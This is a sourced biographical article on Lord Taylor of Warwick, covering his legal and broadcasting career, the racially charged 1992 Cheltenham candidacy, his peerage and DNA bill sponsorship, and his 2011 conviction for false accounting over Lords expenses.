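# John Taylor, Lord Taylor of Warwick: barrister, broadcaster and non-affiliated peer

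## Work as a barrister, part-time judge and broadcaster

John Taylor, Lord Taylor of Warwick (born 21 September 1952), is a British former barrister and broadcaster who has sat since 1996 in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament. As a life peer, he holds his title and seat for life but cannot pass them to his children. He became widely known in December 1990, when the Conservatives selected him as their candidate for Cheltenham and the choice of a Black candidate split the local party. He narrowly lost the election there in 1992. The Bar Standards Board's *Lord John David Beckett Taylor of Warwick* records that Southwark Crown Court convicted him in 2011 of six offences of false accounting. The case concerned his parliamentary expenses. By then he had resigned the Conservative whip, which meant leaving the party's group in Parliament but keeping his seat. He has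 since sat as a non-affiliated peer, belonging neither to a party group nor to the Crossbenchers, who are organised independents. He now often questions ministers about artificial intelligence. *Taylor Tabled 2025* lists his questions from 18 December 2025 on chatbots and mental health and on AI in banking.

### Training and practice

A barrister is a lawyer in England and Wales who specialises in arguing cases in court. Taylor studied English literature and law at Keele University, according to Bernard (2011), in *John Taylor (1952- )*. The CV from his website, reproduced in Powerbase's *Lord John Taylor of Warwick*, lists only a law degree, dated 1976. He then did his vocational training at the Inns of Court School of Law in London. In February 1978 Gray's Inn, one of the four London societies that admit barristers, called him to the Bar, meaning it admitted him to the profession. That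 date comes from the regulator, so it is more reliable than most dates in his early career.

The CV also lists the Gray's Inn Advocacy Award for 1978. Taylor has claimed a second student prize, the Norman Tapp Memorial Prize for mooting (arguing points of law in mock appeals).

A newly called barrister must complete pupillage, an apprenticeship that normally lasts a year, before taking cases independently. The pupil spends the first half watching an experienced barrister and may begin to appear in court in the second. Taylor did his pupillage at 1 Dr Johnson's Buildings, a set of chambers (offices shared by self-employed barristers). He then joined the same chambers as Kenneth Clarke, the Conservative politician who later became Justice Secretary, and practised on the Midland and Oxford Circuit, a regional grouping of courts and the barristers who work in them.

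These details come from biographical profiles, not from any official record. The only book about Taylor in general circulation is a 52-page biography by Onyekachi Wambu, which Bookshare's *John Taylor Lord Taylor of Warwick* dates to 2000. It belongs to a children's series on Black role models, and the publisher's page, Penguin's *John Taylor Lord Taylor of Warwick*, describes it as a story told through in-depth interviews. Given that format, Wambu probably did not check Taylor's recollections very rigorously.

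UK Parliament's official list of his posts, *Lord Taylor of Warwick*, lists him as a barrister from 1980 to 2012. The start date, two years after his call to the bar, is not necessarily a mistake, since pupillage and the search for a permanent place in chambers could easily have filled the gap. A disciplinary tribunal disbarred him in 2012.

Taylor's early speeches in the Lords give the best idea of what he was like as a barrister. His first, on the *Police Bill*, is undated on his website, but he probably gave it on 11 November 1996, because he said the House was that day remembering the dead of two world wars. In it he recalled defending a car dealer who owned homes and nightclubs around the world and whose cars "tended to be stolen". The client came to a preliminary hearing in a chauffeured Rolls-Royce and afterwards offered a lift to Taylor, who was standing at a bus stop in the rain.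 The prosecution later collapsed because the police could not fill technical gaps in the evidence. Taylor used the story to argue that the bill would help the police build complicated cases.

On 27 January 1997, Taylor spoke in the House of Lords on a bill to introduce mandatory and minimum sentences (Hansard, *HL Deb 27 January 1997 vol 577 cc967-1074*, 1997). His *Crime (Sentences) Bill* speech began with a 23-year-old labourer whom he had defended "a few months ago" in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime. The man had pleaded guilty to several burglaries and wanted one last chance to stay out of prison. Taylor had already asked for a last chance on his behalf twice that year, and the same judge was sitting. The man went to prison and worked out his release date within ten minutes.

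In that speech, Taylor supported the bill, which would have made judges state publicly which exceptional circumstances justified a departure from the mandatory sentence. Under the existing practice, a judge could shorten the sentence of a defendant who had informed on other criminals without giving the reason in open court. Taylor pointed out, as one might expect from a barrister who had represented such defendants, that informers would fear reprisals if a judge had to mention their help aloud, and that the police might lose a source of information. Some years later, in the *Criminal Justice (Mode of Trial) Bill* debate on limiting defendants' right to choose trial by jury, he drew on his practice again. He told the House that he had represented a number of Black clients in the criminal courts and that they simply wanted a fair trial.

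None of these stories names a case, and a few are plainly old courtroom jokes, such as the one about a client jailed for something he "did not do", which was wipe his fingerprints off the safe. But burglary, shoplifting and stolen cars are routine work for a criminal defence barrister. If the burglar's hearing took place a few months before January 1997, Taylor was still appearing in the Crown Court at about the time he took his seat in the Lords.

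### Part-time judge

Taylor also sat as a judge, though neither his website nor UK Parliament's page makes clear on what terms. He was a part-time deputy district judge in the magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crime. Deputies sit for a limited number of days a year for a daily fee and do other work in between, whereas full district judges are salaried and have no other practice. Parliament's page lists the post only as "District Judge", which could lead a reader to think he was a full-time judge. It also lists him as an immigration judge, a post that involves hearing appeals against the Home Office's decisions on who may enter or stay in the country.

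Lord Irvine, who then appointed judges as Lord Chancellor, explained in a Hansard answer, *HL Deb 28 April 1999 vol 600 c41WA* (1999), that part-time judges, unlike full-time ones, did not have to give up commitments such as company directorships. They only had to tell the parties about any interest that might create an appearance of conflict. Taylor could therefore properly combine days on the bench with a seat in the Lords and several boards. Lord Irvine added that he would not generally give a full-time post to anyone who had not first done well in a part-time one, so a part-time appointment was the usual first step for a barrister with judicial ambitions rather than a mark of unusual distinction.

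It is less clear when he became a judge. His CV has the entry "Appointed by Lord Chancellor as Judge" under 1997, while Parliament's list begins in 1998 with the immigration post and dates the district judgeship to 1999. The two sources also differ on other posts.

| Post | CV, as copied by Powerbase | UK Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Barrister | called 1978 | 1980–2012 |
| Solihull councillor | 1986–90 | 1988–90 |
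| Special adviser, Home Office | 1990–91 | 1990–92 |
| Board member, North West Thames Regional Health Authority | 1992–94 | 1992–93 |
| Judge | appointed 1997 | immigration judge 1998–2012; district judge 1999–2012 |

Most of these differences are small, and they do not all favour him. The CV gives him a longer period on the council and the health authority, while Parliament's list gives him a longer one at the Home Office. They look more like loose record-keeping than anything deliberate. Two of the three judicial dates would be consistent if he was appointed late in 1997 and first sat in 1998, but that is a guess.

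The 2012 end date for both judicial posts is also doubtful evidence of when he last sat, because he was disbarred that year and the date may show only when he lost his professional standing. In early 2009 the blogger Richard Wilson copied out the register in which peers declare their outside interests. Taylor's entry lists membership of a Bar Council committee on equal opportunities but no Bar practice or judicial post, while other peers' entries include "Practising barrister" and "Practising Queen's Counsel". This is weak evidence that he had stopped practising and sitting, because the same entry still lists him as chancellor of Bournemouth University more than two years after he had left.

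### Broadcasting

Taylor worked in communications alongside the law from the early 1990s. UK Parliament lists him as a consultant at Lowe Bell Communications in 1991–92, director of communications for the City Technology Colleges Trust in 1995–96, and a producer and presenter at the BBC's news centre in London from 1994 to 1997. He joined the Royal Television Society in 1994 and the Radio Academy in 1995, which is consistent with the BBC dates. In *My fellow Peers assumed I was the wine waiter*, an article from about 2020, he also recalled working as a producer and presenter in BBC television and radio. If Parliament's years are right, he was still at the BBC when he became a peer.

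The individual programmes are harder to identify. Parliament's list includes *The System on Trial* under 1996 as a BBC Publications title by Taylor, but it is not on his CV. It sounds like a book or booklet, perhaps to accompany a broadcast.

Taylor's own word is the only evidence for the rest. His CV lists three television programmes, *Crime Stalker* on Carlton, *Talk About* on BBC One and *Powerhouse* on Channel 4, and a radio show, *The John Taylor Programme*, on BBC Radio 2. It gives no years for them and does not distinguish between presenting a whole series and presenting an item or two. On his website's page about his television career, he calls the radio show *The John Taylor Show* and describes himself as the only Black host in Britain at the time. On the site's main page, he instead claims that he was at one time one of only two Black television hosts in the country. Nobody can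 test either claim without dates for the programmes.

Parliament lists Lord Taylor of Warwick as a Fox News contributor from 1997, with no end date. His website features Fox interviews about the London bombings of 7 July 2005, Brexit, and Prince Harry and Meghan's conversation with Oprah Winfrey. Fox's website carried an interview with him on Brexit in 2016. In all of these he is a guest explaining British news to an American audience, a looser arrangement than "contributor" might suggest. He says he was the only member of the UK Parliament whom Fox interviewed in 2005. He has also hosted a music show on the radio as "The Soul Baron" and, by his own account, played Hamlet at the Rose Playhouse in London.

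### Film classification, Bournemouth and business

The public posts Taylor held after his peerage are better documented. One was at the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films and videos their age ratings. On 12 November 1998 the BBFC announced that it intended to make Taylor and Janet Lewis Jones its vice-presidents, in place of Monica Sims. Senior appointments at the board went before Parliament because the Video Recordings Act 1984 required the Home Secretary to designate the people responsible for classifying videos. The Home Secretary, Jack Straw, laid his proposal before both houses the same day. In a written answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 12 November 1998 vol 319 c257W* (1998), Straw wrote that the two had "the necessary understanding of the issues" and that he expected them to provide strong leadership with the board's president, Andreas Whittam Smith. The formal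 designation came on 20 January 1999, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 20 January 1999 vol 596 c104WA* (1999).

Taylor stayed for a decade. In July 2008 the trade magazine *Screen International* reported that he and Lewis Jones would step down that November, and that the board had chosen their successors by open competition (Mitchell, 2008). On his website, Lord Taylor of Warwick says that no film received a British rating in those ten years "without going through" him. According to Straw's answer, however, Taylor shared the responsibility with a president and a second vice-president.

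Taylor became chancellor of Bournemouth University in 2001, and Lady Digby was to succeed him in November 2006, according to the university's *Lady Digby Appointed Chancellor*. A British university's chancellor is its ceremonial head, who does not run it but presides at graduations and, as Bournemouth University explains, acts as its ambassador. Taylor was the university's second chancellor, since its *BU names next Chancellor* (2009) describes Lord Phillips as the fourth and Lady Digby's direct successor. Taylor has often called himself the first Black chancellor of any British university, a claim that neither announcement mentions.

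His main connection with financial technology was Currencies Direct, a non-bank company that moves money between currencies for its customers. *Antony Peter Jenkins CBE* (2024), the Bank of England's CV of a later chairman, describes it as the first British specialist of that kind. Companies House's *Company Overview for CURRENCIES DIRECT LIMITED (03041197)* lists Taylor as a director from 19 May 2005 to 20 July 2010. He was a non-executive director, who oversees the managers but does not run the business. Parliament's list also places him on other boards, including those of World Sports Solutions, a sports company (2001–03), and Azibo Group (2007–10). In 2009 he also held a majority of the shares in Warwick Communications, a public relations company.

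Taylor mentioned some of these posts in a House of Lords debate on small firms, introducing himself as a vice-president of the Small Business Bureau and president of a business initiative for African Caribbean people. He has also kept up his interest in financial technology. APPG FinTech, an informal parliamentary group on the subject with members from both houses, publishes a biography of him that takes its wording from his own website.

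More recently his business interests have moved towards artificial intelligence. *Lord Taylor of Warwick*, a page on the website Consolidate that copies the Lords register, lists consultancies with Faction AI Holdings, a Texan data analytics company, in November 2024; Automated Analytics, an AI data company, in March 2025; and Warwick Advisory Group, which offers AI and management services, in August 2025. Automated Analytics also paid for his visit to Washington in February 2025. In the spring of 2026 a crypto industry alliance and an education technology company paid for him to speak at blockchain conferences in Washington and Miami. The page also lists consultancies in cocktails, food packaging and petrochemicals, and the copied entries give no sums for any of these consultancies.

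## The Cheltenham candidacy of 1992 and the peerage of 1996

### Solihull, Perry Barr and the Home Office

Taylor entered politics in the mid-1980s, while practising as a barrister in the Midlands. He won a by-election to Solihull council in St Alphege, a safe Conservative ward, and kept the seat in May 1988. The second win is probably why UK Parliament lists him as a councillor only from that year. In *Winning The Race*, his website's version of the magazine article about the wine waiter, Taylor says he won over 76% of the vote, which is believable in such a ward. He also calls himself the first Black Conservative councillor elected in the Midlands.

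Taylor stood for Parliament in Birmingham Perry Barr at the 1987 general election and lost by 6,933 votes. In 1990 he became a special adviser at the Home Office, the ministry then responsible for policing, prisons and immigration. Special advisers are political appointees who may give ministers party-political advice, unlike career civil servants. Taylor says he was the first Black person to hold such a post.

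Taylor has never sat in the House of Commons. *Lord John Taylor*, a profile by Diversity & Inclusion Speakers, an agency that books him for talks, wrongly describes him as a "Former Conservative MP for the Constituency of St Alphege" and says he held the seat for two months. St Alphege is a council ward, and there is no parliamentary constituency of that name. UK Parliament lists Solihull council among his political posts, but no Commons seat.

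### The selection and the revolt

Cheltenham, a spa town in Gloucestershire, had elected Conservatives since 1950. Its MP, Charles Irving, was in failing health and planned to retire at the next election, so the party needed a new candidate.

The Cheltenham association probably had a part in selecting Taylor, although some accounts say that Conservative Central Office, the party's national headquarters, chose him. Central Office controlled entry to the national list of approved candidates, a process that the columnist Anderson (2001), in *John Townend is the reason why the Tories should return*, describes as a chat with a party vice-chairman in the old days. Local associations then decided whom to interview, and a later case reported by The Independent illustrates their power. Mohammed Khamisa, an Asian barrister, applied to 13 safe seats and did not get a single interview. Taylor got as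 far as an adoption meeting at Cheltenham Town Hall, so the local association had presumably agreed to have him. Central Office may well have pressed his case, and members who disliked the choice could easily have blamed London for it.

Taylor recalls that a local businessman at the adoption meeting used a racist slur and shouted that Cheltenham did not want him as its MP. He also remembers someone saying that they had no problem with Black people and loved soul music, but that the town had no racism until he came. Dixon (1994) wrote in *Cheltenham cocks a snook at candyfloss* that the objectors claimed to speak for "Old Cheltenham", the traditional society of the elegant Montpellier district, where the Conservatives had their local headquarters. The Independent later wrote that the selection had split the local party and exposed deep-seated racism among many members.

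It is hard to tell how much of the opposition was to Taylor as an outsider rather than as a Black man. He came from Birmingham, and Horwood (2011), in *Cheltenham's Liberal history*, writes that he tactlessly told a television interviewer that Cheltenham was "just a box I ticked on a list". That would have annoyed anyone who wanted a local candidate. But Horwood was the town's Liberal Democrat MP when he wrote this, and he is not always reliable about his party's old opponent. He says Taylor had no campaigning experience, although Taylor had won a council seat twice and fought Perry Barr.

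The row reached Parliament within days. On 4 December 1990, when John Major had been prime minister for less than a week, the Labour MP Dennis Skinner accused him of having already offended "the Welsh, the blacks and others". Major replied that he understood there had been a denial, but that the reported remarks about Taylor "are not sentiments that have any place in our party". Hansard records the exchange under the heading *Henley-on-Thames* because Skinner had nominally asked whether Major would visit the town.

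Three days later the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, told the Labour MP Keith Vaz that Gloucestershire police were investigating statements that a Cheltenham man had allegedly made about Taylor's adoption. His answer, in Hansard (1990), mentions a possible prosecution under the racial hatred provisions of the Public Order Act 1986, which would have required his consent. According to a chronology on the website of UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, the Conservatives expelled a member on 11 December for a racist insult to a Black Conservative candidate, and the member later faced a charge of inciting racial hatred. The entry gives no names, but the insult matches the one Taylor remembers. Other accounts describe several expulsions, without dates.

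Major continued to support Taylor and campaigned for him in Cheltenham before the election. By then the candidacy was international news. Taylor remembers death threats as well as kind letters, and says that *The New York Times* covered the story regularly for two years.

### Why he lost

Taylor lost to the Liberal Democrat Nigel Jones in the general election of 9 April 1992. UK Parliament's *1992 General Election* lists 30,351 votes for Jones and 28,683 for Taylor, a majority of 1,668. Taylor would have won if 835 of Jones's voters, about 1.3% of everyone who voted in Cheltenham, had chosen him instead.

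The Conservative lead in Cheltenham had shrunk a good deal since 1979, though the press had called the seat safe. *Lord Salisbury's Black Man* (Chowdharay-Best, 1991) did so in *The Spectator* two months after the row began.

| Election | Conservative | Main opponent | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charles Irving | Nigel Jones, Liberal | Conservative, 10,538 |
| 1983 | Charles Irving | Richard Holme, Liberal | Conservative, roughly half the 1979 figure |
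| 1987 | Charles Irving | Richard Holme, Liberal | Conservative, 4,896 |
| 1992 | John Taylor | Nigel Jones, Liberal Democrat | Liberal Democrat, 1,668 |
| 1997 | John Todman | Nigel Jones, Liberal Democrat | Liberal Democrat, 6,645 |

Horwood argues from this history that the Liberal Democrats, who had been gaining ground for years and already dominated council elections, were going to win Cheltenham sooner or later. He considers attributing the victory to Taylor's colour unjust to those years of campaigning and to Jones's anti-racist politics. The change in vote shares gives his argument some support. Labour's share fell from 18% in 1979, according to UK Parliament's *1979 General Election*, to 6% in 1992, while the Liberal share rose from 30% to 47% and the Conservative share fell from 51% to 45%. Much of Jones's vote therefore probably came from people who would once have voted Labour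 but now backed whoever could beat the Conservatives.

The advance was uneven, though. Irving's majority halved in 1983 and then hardly moved in 1987. More than half of the total shift between 1979 and 1992 came in 1992, when Taylor stood. Horwood's plausible explanation is that Irving was hugely popular and had been holding back the advance. Any successor would have lost Irving's personal vote, whatever their race.

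The Cheltenham result looks stranger beside the national one. According to Wikipedia's *1992 United Kingdom general election*, the Conservatives' share of the vote fell by 0.3 percentage points from 1987 and the Liberal Democrats' by 4.8. The national swing, which is the average of one party's gain and the other's loss, was therefore a little over two points from the Liberal Democrats to the Conservatives. In Cheltenham it was about five points the other way, assuming that roughly as many people voted there in 1987 as in 1992. So Taylor did about seven points worse than the national pattern would suggest, and he would have won comfortably if Cheltenham had followed it.

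That gap is too large to ignore, but it includes the effects of everything peculiar to Cheltenham in 1992: Irving's retirement, a public quarrel in the local party, tactical voting, and prejudice. It may also reflect a regional trend, since the Liberal Democrats could have done well across the west of England, so a regional swing would be a fairer comparison than the national one.

In a letter to *The Spectator*, *Cheltenham races*, the Cheltenham resident Ralph Prothero (2005) answered the writer Germaine Greer, who had implied that Taylor lost because he was Black. Prothero pointed out that the swing against the Conservatives was bigger in neighbouring Gloucester, where their candidate was white. But the Conservatives' main opponent in Gloucester was Labour, which came second with 23,801 votes, more than twice the Liberal Democrat total, according to UK Parliament's *UK general election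 results 1832*. Labour's vote was rising nationally while the Liberal Democrats' was falling, so a swing to Labour in Gloucester is much less surprising than a swing to Jones in Cheltenham.

The next election does not help much either. UK Parliament's *1997 General Election* records that Jones beat a different Conservative by 6,645 votes, so he could at least win without Taylor as his opponent. But Conservatives did badly almost everywhere in 1997, the year of Labour's landslide. The turnout figures also imply that Cheltenham had about 12,000 fewer registered voters than in 1992, probably because its boundaries had changed.

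No study seems to have estimated the effect of Taylor's race in 1992. The closest is Ipsos' *Effect Of Candidate Ethnicity In The British General Elections*, which covers the 1997 and 2001 elections. Ipsos looked at seats where a party had replaced a white candidate with a Black or Asian one, or the reverse, and compared the change in its vote with the change in seats where the candidates' ethnicity had stayed the same. A minority candidate reduced Labour's vote by about 3.6 percentage points and the Liberal Democrats' by about 1.5. The estimate for the Conservatives was 0.6, too small to distinguish from chance.

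In Cheltenham, where 64,107 people cast valid votes, Labour's penalty would have come to about 2,300 votes, more than Jones's majority. The Liberal Democrats' penalty would have been about 970 votes, enough to lose Taylor the seat only if most of those people voted for Jones instead of staying at home. The Conservative penalty would have been about 415 votes, and Taylor would still have lost without it.

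But the Conservative figure is a poor guide to 1992. Ipsos noted that nearly all the party's minority candidates had stood in seats that were safe for other parties, and that by 1997 the Conservatives had lost most of their floating voters, who are probably the most likely to be put off by a candidate's race. In 1992 they still had many such voters to lose. Ipsos also warned that its averages prove nothing about any single constituency, and that activists might work less hard for a minority candidate. That is a serious possibility in Cheltenham, where part of the association had not wanted Taylor.

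*Candidate Ethnicity and Vote Choice in Britain* (2014) later found a larger effect. Ethnic minority candidates in 2010 lost on average about 4% of the three-party vote among white voters, mainly because people with anti-immigrant feelings were less willing to vote for Muslims.

In a national poll in December 1990, mentioned in the UNHCR chronology, 39% of Conservative supporters and 29% of Labour supporters admitted to being racially prejudiced. It is unclear how many of them let that prejudice affect their vote. Anderson has alleged that Liberal canvassers used racist language on Cheltenham's doorsteps, but he offered no evidence, so it would be wrong to rely on the claim.

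Taylor's own view was more measured. In October 1993 he conceded for the first time that race was a factor in his defeat, as Wynn Davies reported in *Tory lawyer accuses party leadership of racial insensitivity*, but he insisted that it was not *the* factor and pointed out that he had won 29,000 votes. This seems about right, but the contest was so close that a minor factor could have been decisive. Prejudice probably lost him votes, as did Irving's retirement and the quarrel in the local party, and any one of the three could have lost him the seat.

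### The peerage

Taylor publicly criticised his party after Cheltenham. In the interview with Wynn Davies, he called the social security secretary, Peter Lilley, a "squirt" for attacking foreigners who claimed benefits, and described Major's reaction to a British National Party by-election victory as "weak". He complained that the party's idea of a race relations policy was a few receptions for Asian millionaires. He had not ruled out standing in Cheltenham again.

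On Major's recommendation, Taylor became a life peer as Baron Taylor of Warwick on 2 October 1996. Anderson, who thought little of Taylor, described the peerage as "handsome compensation for a defeated candidate" and argued that the Conservatives needed Black faces. Those motives are plausible, though Taylor also had a legal career and Home Office experience.

Taylor was the first Black Conservative peer and the third peer of Afro-Caribbean ancestry, though people sometimes assume he was the first Black peer. The cricketer Learie Constantine entered the Lords in 1969, and the doctor and Labour politician David Pitt in 1975. Both had died by 1996, so Taylor appears to be right that he was the only Black member when he arrived. Diversity & Inclusion Speakers calls him the youngest peer, which is very unlikely. He was 44, young for a life peer, but the House still had hundreds of hereditary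 members, some of whom had inherited their seats early in life. Taylor says that on his first day an elderly viscount took him for a waiter and asked for a gin and tonic.

### The DNA database

Taylor makes his best-known claim about his work in Parliament in *Winning The Race*: "My Bill established Britain's first DNA database". The biography published by APPG FinTech makes the same claim and identifies the bill as the one that became the Criminal Evidence (Amendment) Act 1997.

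The DNA database was nearly two years old when Taylor introduced his bill. The police had launched it on 10 April 1995, after the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 gave them wider powers to take samples. By February 1997 it held more than 110,000 profiles of individuals and almost 9,000 from crime scenes, and had produced 3,269 matches, according to the Lords debate on the bill (Hansard, 1997). Taylor told the House that the bill would "build on the tremendous success of the DNA database so far".

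The bill closed a gap in the 1994 Act. That Act let the police take "non-intimate" samples, such as mouth swabs or plucked hairs, without consent from people convicted of a recordable offence, but only if the conviction dated from 10 April 1995 or later. Thousands of serious offenders already in prison were therefore missing from the database. The *Criminal Evidence (Amendment) Act 1997* extended the power to people with earlier convictions for burglary or listed sexual and violent offences, if they were still in prison or detained under the Mental Health Act. It also covered certain people whom a court had found unfit to plead or not guilty by reason of insanity, but it did not set up a database.

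Taylor expected the change to add about 7,750 offenders, increasing the number of people on file by about 7%. He told the Lords that a small number of men were probably responsible for a large share of sexual offences, and that some of the prisoners added to the file might have committed unsolved crimes. He opened his speech with the murder of Naomi Smith, a 15-year-old whose killer had recently been convicted with the help of DNA.

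Nigel Evans, the Conservative MP for Ribble Valley, had proposed the bill in the House of Commons as a private member's bill, meaning one that a backbencher rather than a minister brings forward. In Hansard's *DNA Database*, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, congratulates Evans on guiding it through. A bill also needs a sponsor in the second chamber, and Taylor sponsored this one in the Lords. Hansard's *Criminal Evidence (Amendment) Bill* (1997) lists it there for only five weeks, from 27 January to 3 March.

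Even Evans may have had little to do with the wording. In the Lords debate, the Labour peer Lord McIntosh of Haringey supported the bill but said that the Home Office had clearly drafted it, to repair defects in its own 1994 Act. He objected that the government was using up backbenchers' few opportunities to propose their own laws. Taylor did not dispute this. He replied that he noted Lord McIntosh's comments about the past and was delighted that McIntosh was now prepared to look to the future.

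## The expenses conviction and the loss of party and profession

### Lords allowances before 2010

Taylor's peerage carried no salary. Until 2010 most members of the House of Lords could only claim expenses, under the Members' Reimbursement Scheme, and the amount depended mainly on how often they attended. They could claim a daily allowance for meals and incidental travel, another for office costs, and the cost of travelling between home and Westminster. The largest allowance was for nights in London. Under the rules for 2001 to 2004, set out in UK Parliament's *Eligibility to Claim*, peers could claim it for staying in the capital if their main home was too far away for daily travel. Peers whose main home was outside Greater London could also put it towards the upkeep of a second home in the city.

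A peer could therefore claim much more with a main address outside London. The Senior Salaries Review Body's *Review of financial support for Members of the House of Lords* (2009) gives the maximum rates from August 2008, nine months after Taylor's last false claim, as £86.50 a day for subsistence, £75 for office costs and £174 for a night in London. A peer who lived in London could claim up to £161.50 for a day's attendance, while one who lived outside could claim up to £335.50, plus the cost of a longer journey.

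The House did not require receipts for any of these three allowances, or for car journeys. Peers signed a form certifying that they had incurred the expense, and officials had no means of checking. The review body, which advises the government on public sector pay, found the rules ambiguous about what counted as a main home and about whether the daily sums were entitlements or upper limits. Some peers told it that they claimed close to the maximum, whatever they had spent, because they could not otherwise afford to do the work. About a tenth of peers claimed nothing.

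### The charges and the trial

Taylor lived in Ealing, less than ten miles from Parliament. He told the House that his main home was in Oxford, and he claimed for a 59-mile journey and for nights in London, according to Wright's report in The Independent on the opening of the trial. The Oxford house belonged to a relative's partner. Taylor had visited it only twice and never stayed there, according to The Independent's *Peer jailed for expenses fraud* (2011). The case covered six claims between March 2006 and October 2007, which ranged from £1,347.30 to £2,421.80 and totalled £11,277.80.

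Prosecutors charged Taylor in July 2010, and he resigned the Conservative whip on 16 July. By contrast, the party withdrew the whip from Lord Hanningfield, the other peer who stood trial over expenses. Taylor's directorship at Currencies Direct ended on 20 July. UK Parliament lists several other posts that ended in 2010, including his seat on the board of Azibo Group and his roles with the children's charities Kidscape and the Variety Club. It gives no reasons, but the charges probably explain at least some of these departures.

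False accounting is an offence under section 17 of the Theft Act 1968, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A person commits it by falsifying a document needed for accounting, or by using one that he knows is or may be misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular. He must also act dishonestly, with a view to gain or with intent to cause someone a loss. Dishonesty is a separate requirement, so a jury could find a claim form false and still acquit a peer who might honestly have believed that the House allowed such claims.

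In his defence, Taylor told the jury that he had taken a drop in income to become a working peer and that senior colleagues had advised him to make such claims "in lieu of salary". He said peers commonly claimed for journeys they had not made and gave a false main address, and that he had thought this acceptable as long as he had a "family connection" with the property. His barrister, Mohammed Khamisa QC, called his conduct "clumsy, illogical and stupid, but not a deliberate attempt to lie", according to the BBC's *Lord Taylor guilty of making false expenses claims*. Khamisa had probably once sought a safe Conservative seat himself.

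The prosecutor, Helen Law, accepted that the scheme was "lightly policed" and open to abuse, but argued that Taylor knew this and took advantage of it. She told the jury that a lawyer and legislator should have realised something was wrong, and that someone whose job pays too little should ask for a rise or leave.

The review body's findings partly support Taylor's account, because they confirm that some peers treated the allowances as income. But a peer who claims the full overnight rate after a cheap night in London is at least staying away from a real home, and Taylor had no home in Oxford. The ambiguity about main homes could have helped a peer who divided the week between two houses, but it is hard to see how it could have helped him.

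Channel 4 News' *Former Tory peer jailed for expenses fraud* (2011) reported that about 15 peers had declined to give evidence for him. This left the jury with little besides his word that he had been given the advice. The refusals do not prove that nobody gave it, since anyone who confirmed it in court would have invited questions about their own claims.

On 25 January 2011, the jury at Southwark Crown Court convicted Taylor on all six counts by a majority of 11 to 1, after just over five hours of deliberation. According to The Independent's *Lord Taylor of Warwick guilty of fiddling expenses*, he was the first parliamentarian a jury found guilty in the expenses scandal. The MPs convicted before him had pleaded guilty.

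### The sentence

Mr Justice Saunders waited until Lord Hanningfield's trial was over, and on 31 May 2011 sentenced Taylor to 12 months in prison. In January he had reminded the jury of Taylor's good character and his work for other people. At sentencing he called Taylor "a role model to many" and, in a passage quoted by the legal blog ObiterJ (2011), spoke of the "quiet dignity and humour" of much of his public life.

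Khamisa had asked the judge to treat the offences as "a single monumental error of judgment", but the judge said that Taylor had thrown his achievements away "not by one stupid action but by a protracted course of dishonesty". The scheme relied on trust because the House assumed that people who had earned a peerage would be honest. Taylor had also lied to journalists who were looking into his expenses, and his use of the Oxford address had distressed the person who lived there.

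According to The Independent's *Former Tory peer jailed for expenses fraud*, the judge found that Taylor gave a false reason when he asked his relative whether he could have letters sent to Oxford. He was really afraid that the post office might return letters from the House of Lords, which would have revealed that he did not live in Oxford. This is particularly hard to reconcile with an honest misunderstanding, because someone who thought a family connection was enough would have had no reason to worry about returned letters.

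After the verdict, Taylor told a probation officer that he fully accepted his guilt and felt remorse. The judge gave him credit for this but pointed out that it meant he had not told the truth on oath. Khamisa asked for a suspended sentence, but Saunders refused because of the breach of trust and the damage to Parliament's reputation.

Taylor's sentence was about average for the expenses scandal. The Independent listed the sums involved and most of the sentences the day after the hearing. Lord Hanningfield was sentenced later.

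| Parliamentarian | Sum | Plea | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliot Morley | £32,000 | guilty | 16 months |
| David Chaytor | £18,350 | guilty | 18 months |
| Eric Illsley | £14,000 | guilty | 12 months |
| Lord Hanningfield | £13,808 | not guilty | 9 months |
| Lord Taylor of Warwick | £11,278 | not guilty | 12 months |
| Jim Devine | £8,385 | not guilty | 16 months |

The judge does not seem to have singled Taylor out for harsh treatment. English courts normally shorten a sentence for a guilty plea. Taylor pleaded not guilty, yet he received the same term as Illsley, who had pleaded guilty over a slightly larger sum, and four months less than Devine, who had also pleaded not guilty.

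Taylor appears not to have appealed. His solicitors said on the day of the sentence that he fully accepted the court's decision. Lord Hanningfield tried to appeal, arguing mainly that the judge had misdirected the jury about Hanningfield's belief that he was following accepted custom and practice. The Court of Appeal called his grounds "unarguable", according to The Independent's *Lord Hanningfield loses expenses conviction plea*. An appeal based on what other peers had told Taylor would therefore probably have failed too.

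He spent a month in Wandsworth Prison in London, sharing a cell with Elliot Morley for part of that time, and then moved to Standford Hill, an open prison in Kent. There he cleaned toilets, helped other prisoners with reading and gave them legal advice. He was released on licence in September 2011, with an electronic tag, after serving about a third of his term.

His public statements that November were less clear than his admission to the probation officer. In the BBC's *Jailed peer 'has Lords role to play' on prison reform*, he said that he had thought he was acting within the rules but had to accept that he was wrong. HuffPost UK reported that he told BBC Radio 5 Live the rules were "very vague" and that even now a peer only had to visit a main residence once a month. Two visits to Oxford would not have met that standard over the 20 months of his claims. His statement that he had believed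 he was within the rules also conflicted with the jury's finding of dishonesty, which he had apparently accepted.

### Suspension and disbarment

The House of Lords paused its own investigation during the criminal case. Its independent Commissioner for Standards then found that Taylor had wrongly claimed £24,311.70, more than twice the sum in the trial, and had repaid it all, according to UK Parliament's *House of Lords suspends Lord Hanningfield and Lord Taylor of Warwick* (2011). The Commissioner probably looked at more claims than the six the prosecution chose. Taylor accepted the finding that he had broken the rules, according to UK Parliament's *Privileges and Conduct Committee reports on Lord Hanningfield and Lord Taylor* (2011).

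On 9 November 2011 the House agreed without a vote to suspend Taylor for 12 months, backdated to the day of his sentence. The suspension therefore ran alongside the prison term, and more than five months of it had already passed. He was away for longer than 12 months because he had stayed out of the House at its request since January.

Lord Dobbs, a Conservative who had campaigned for Taylor when he was trying to become an MP, thought the penalty too light. That morning's newspapers had carried a long interview in which Taylor said his experience of prison would make his contribution more valuable. Dobbs replied that the House "does not exist to provide a means of rehabilitation" (Hansard, 2011). He asked for a letter urging Taylor and Lord Hanningfield not to come back. The Chairman of Committees, Lord Brabazon of Tara, promised only to pass the suggestion on.

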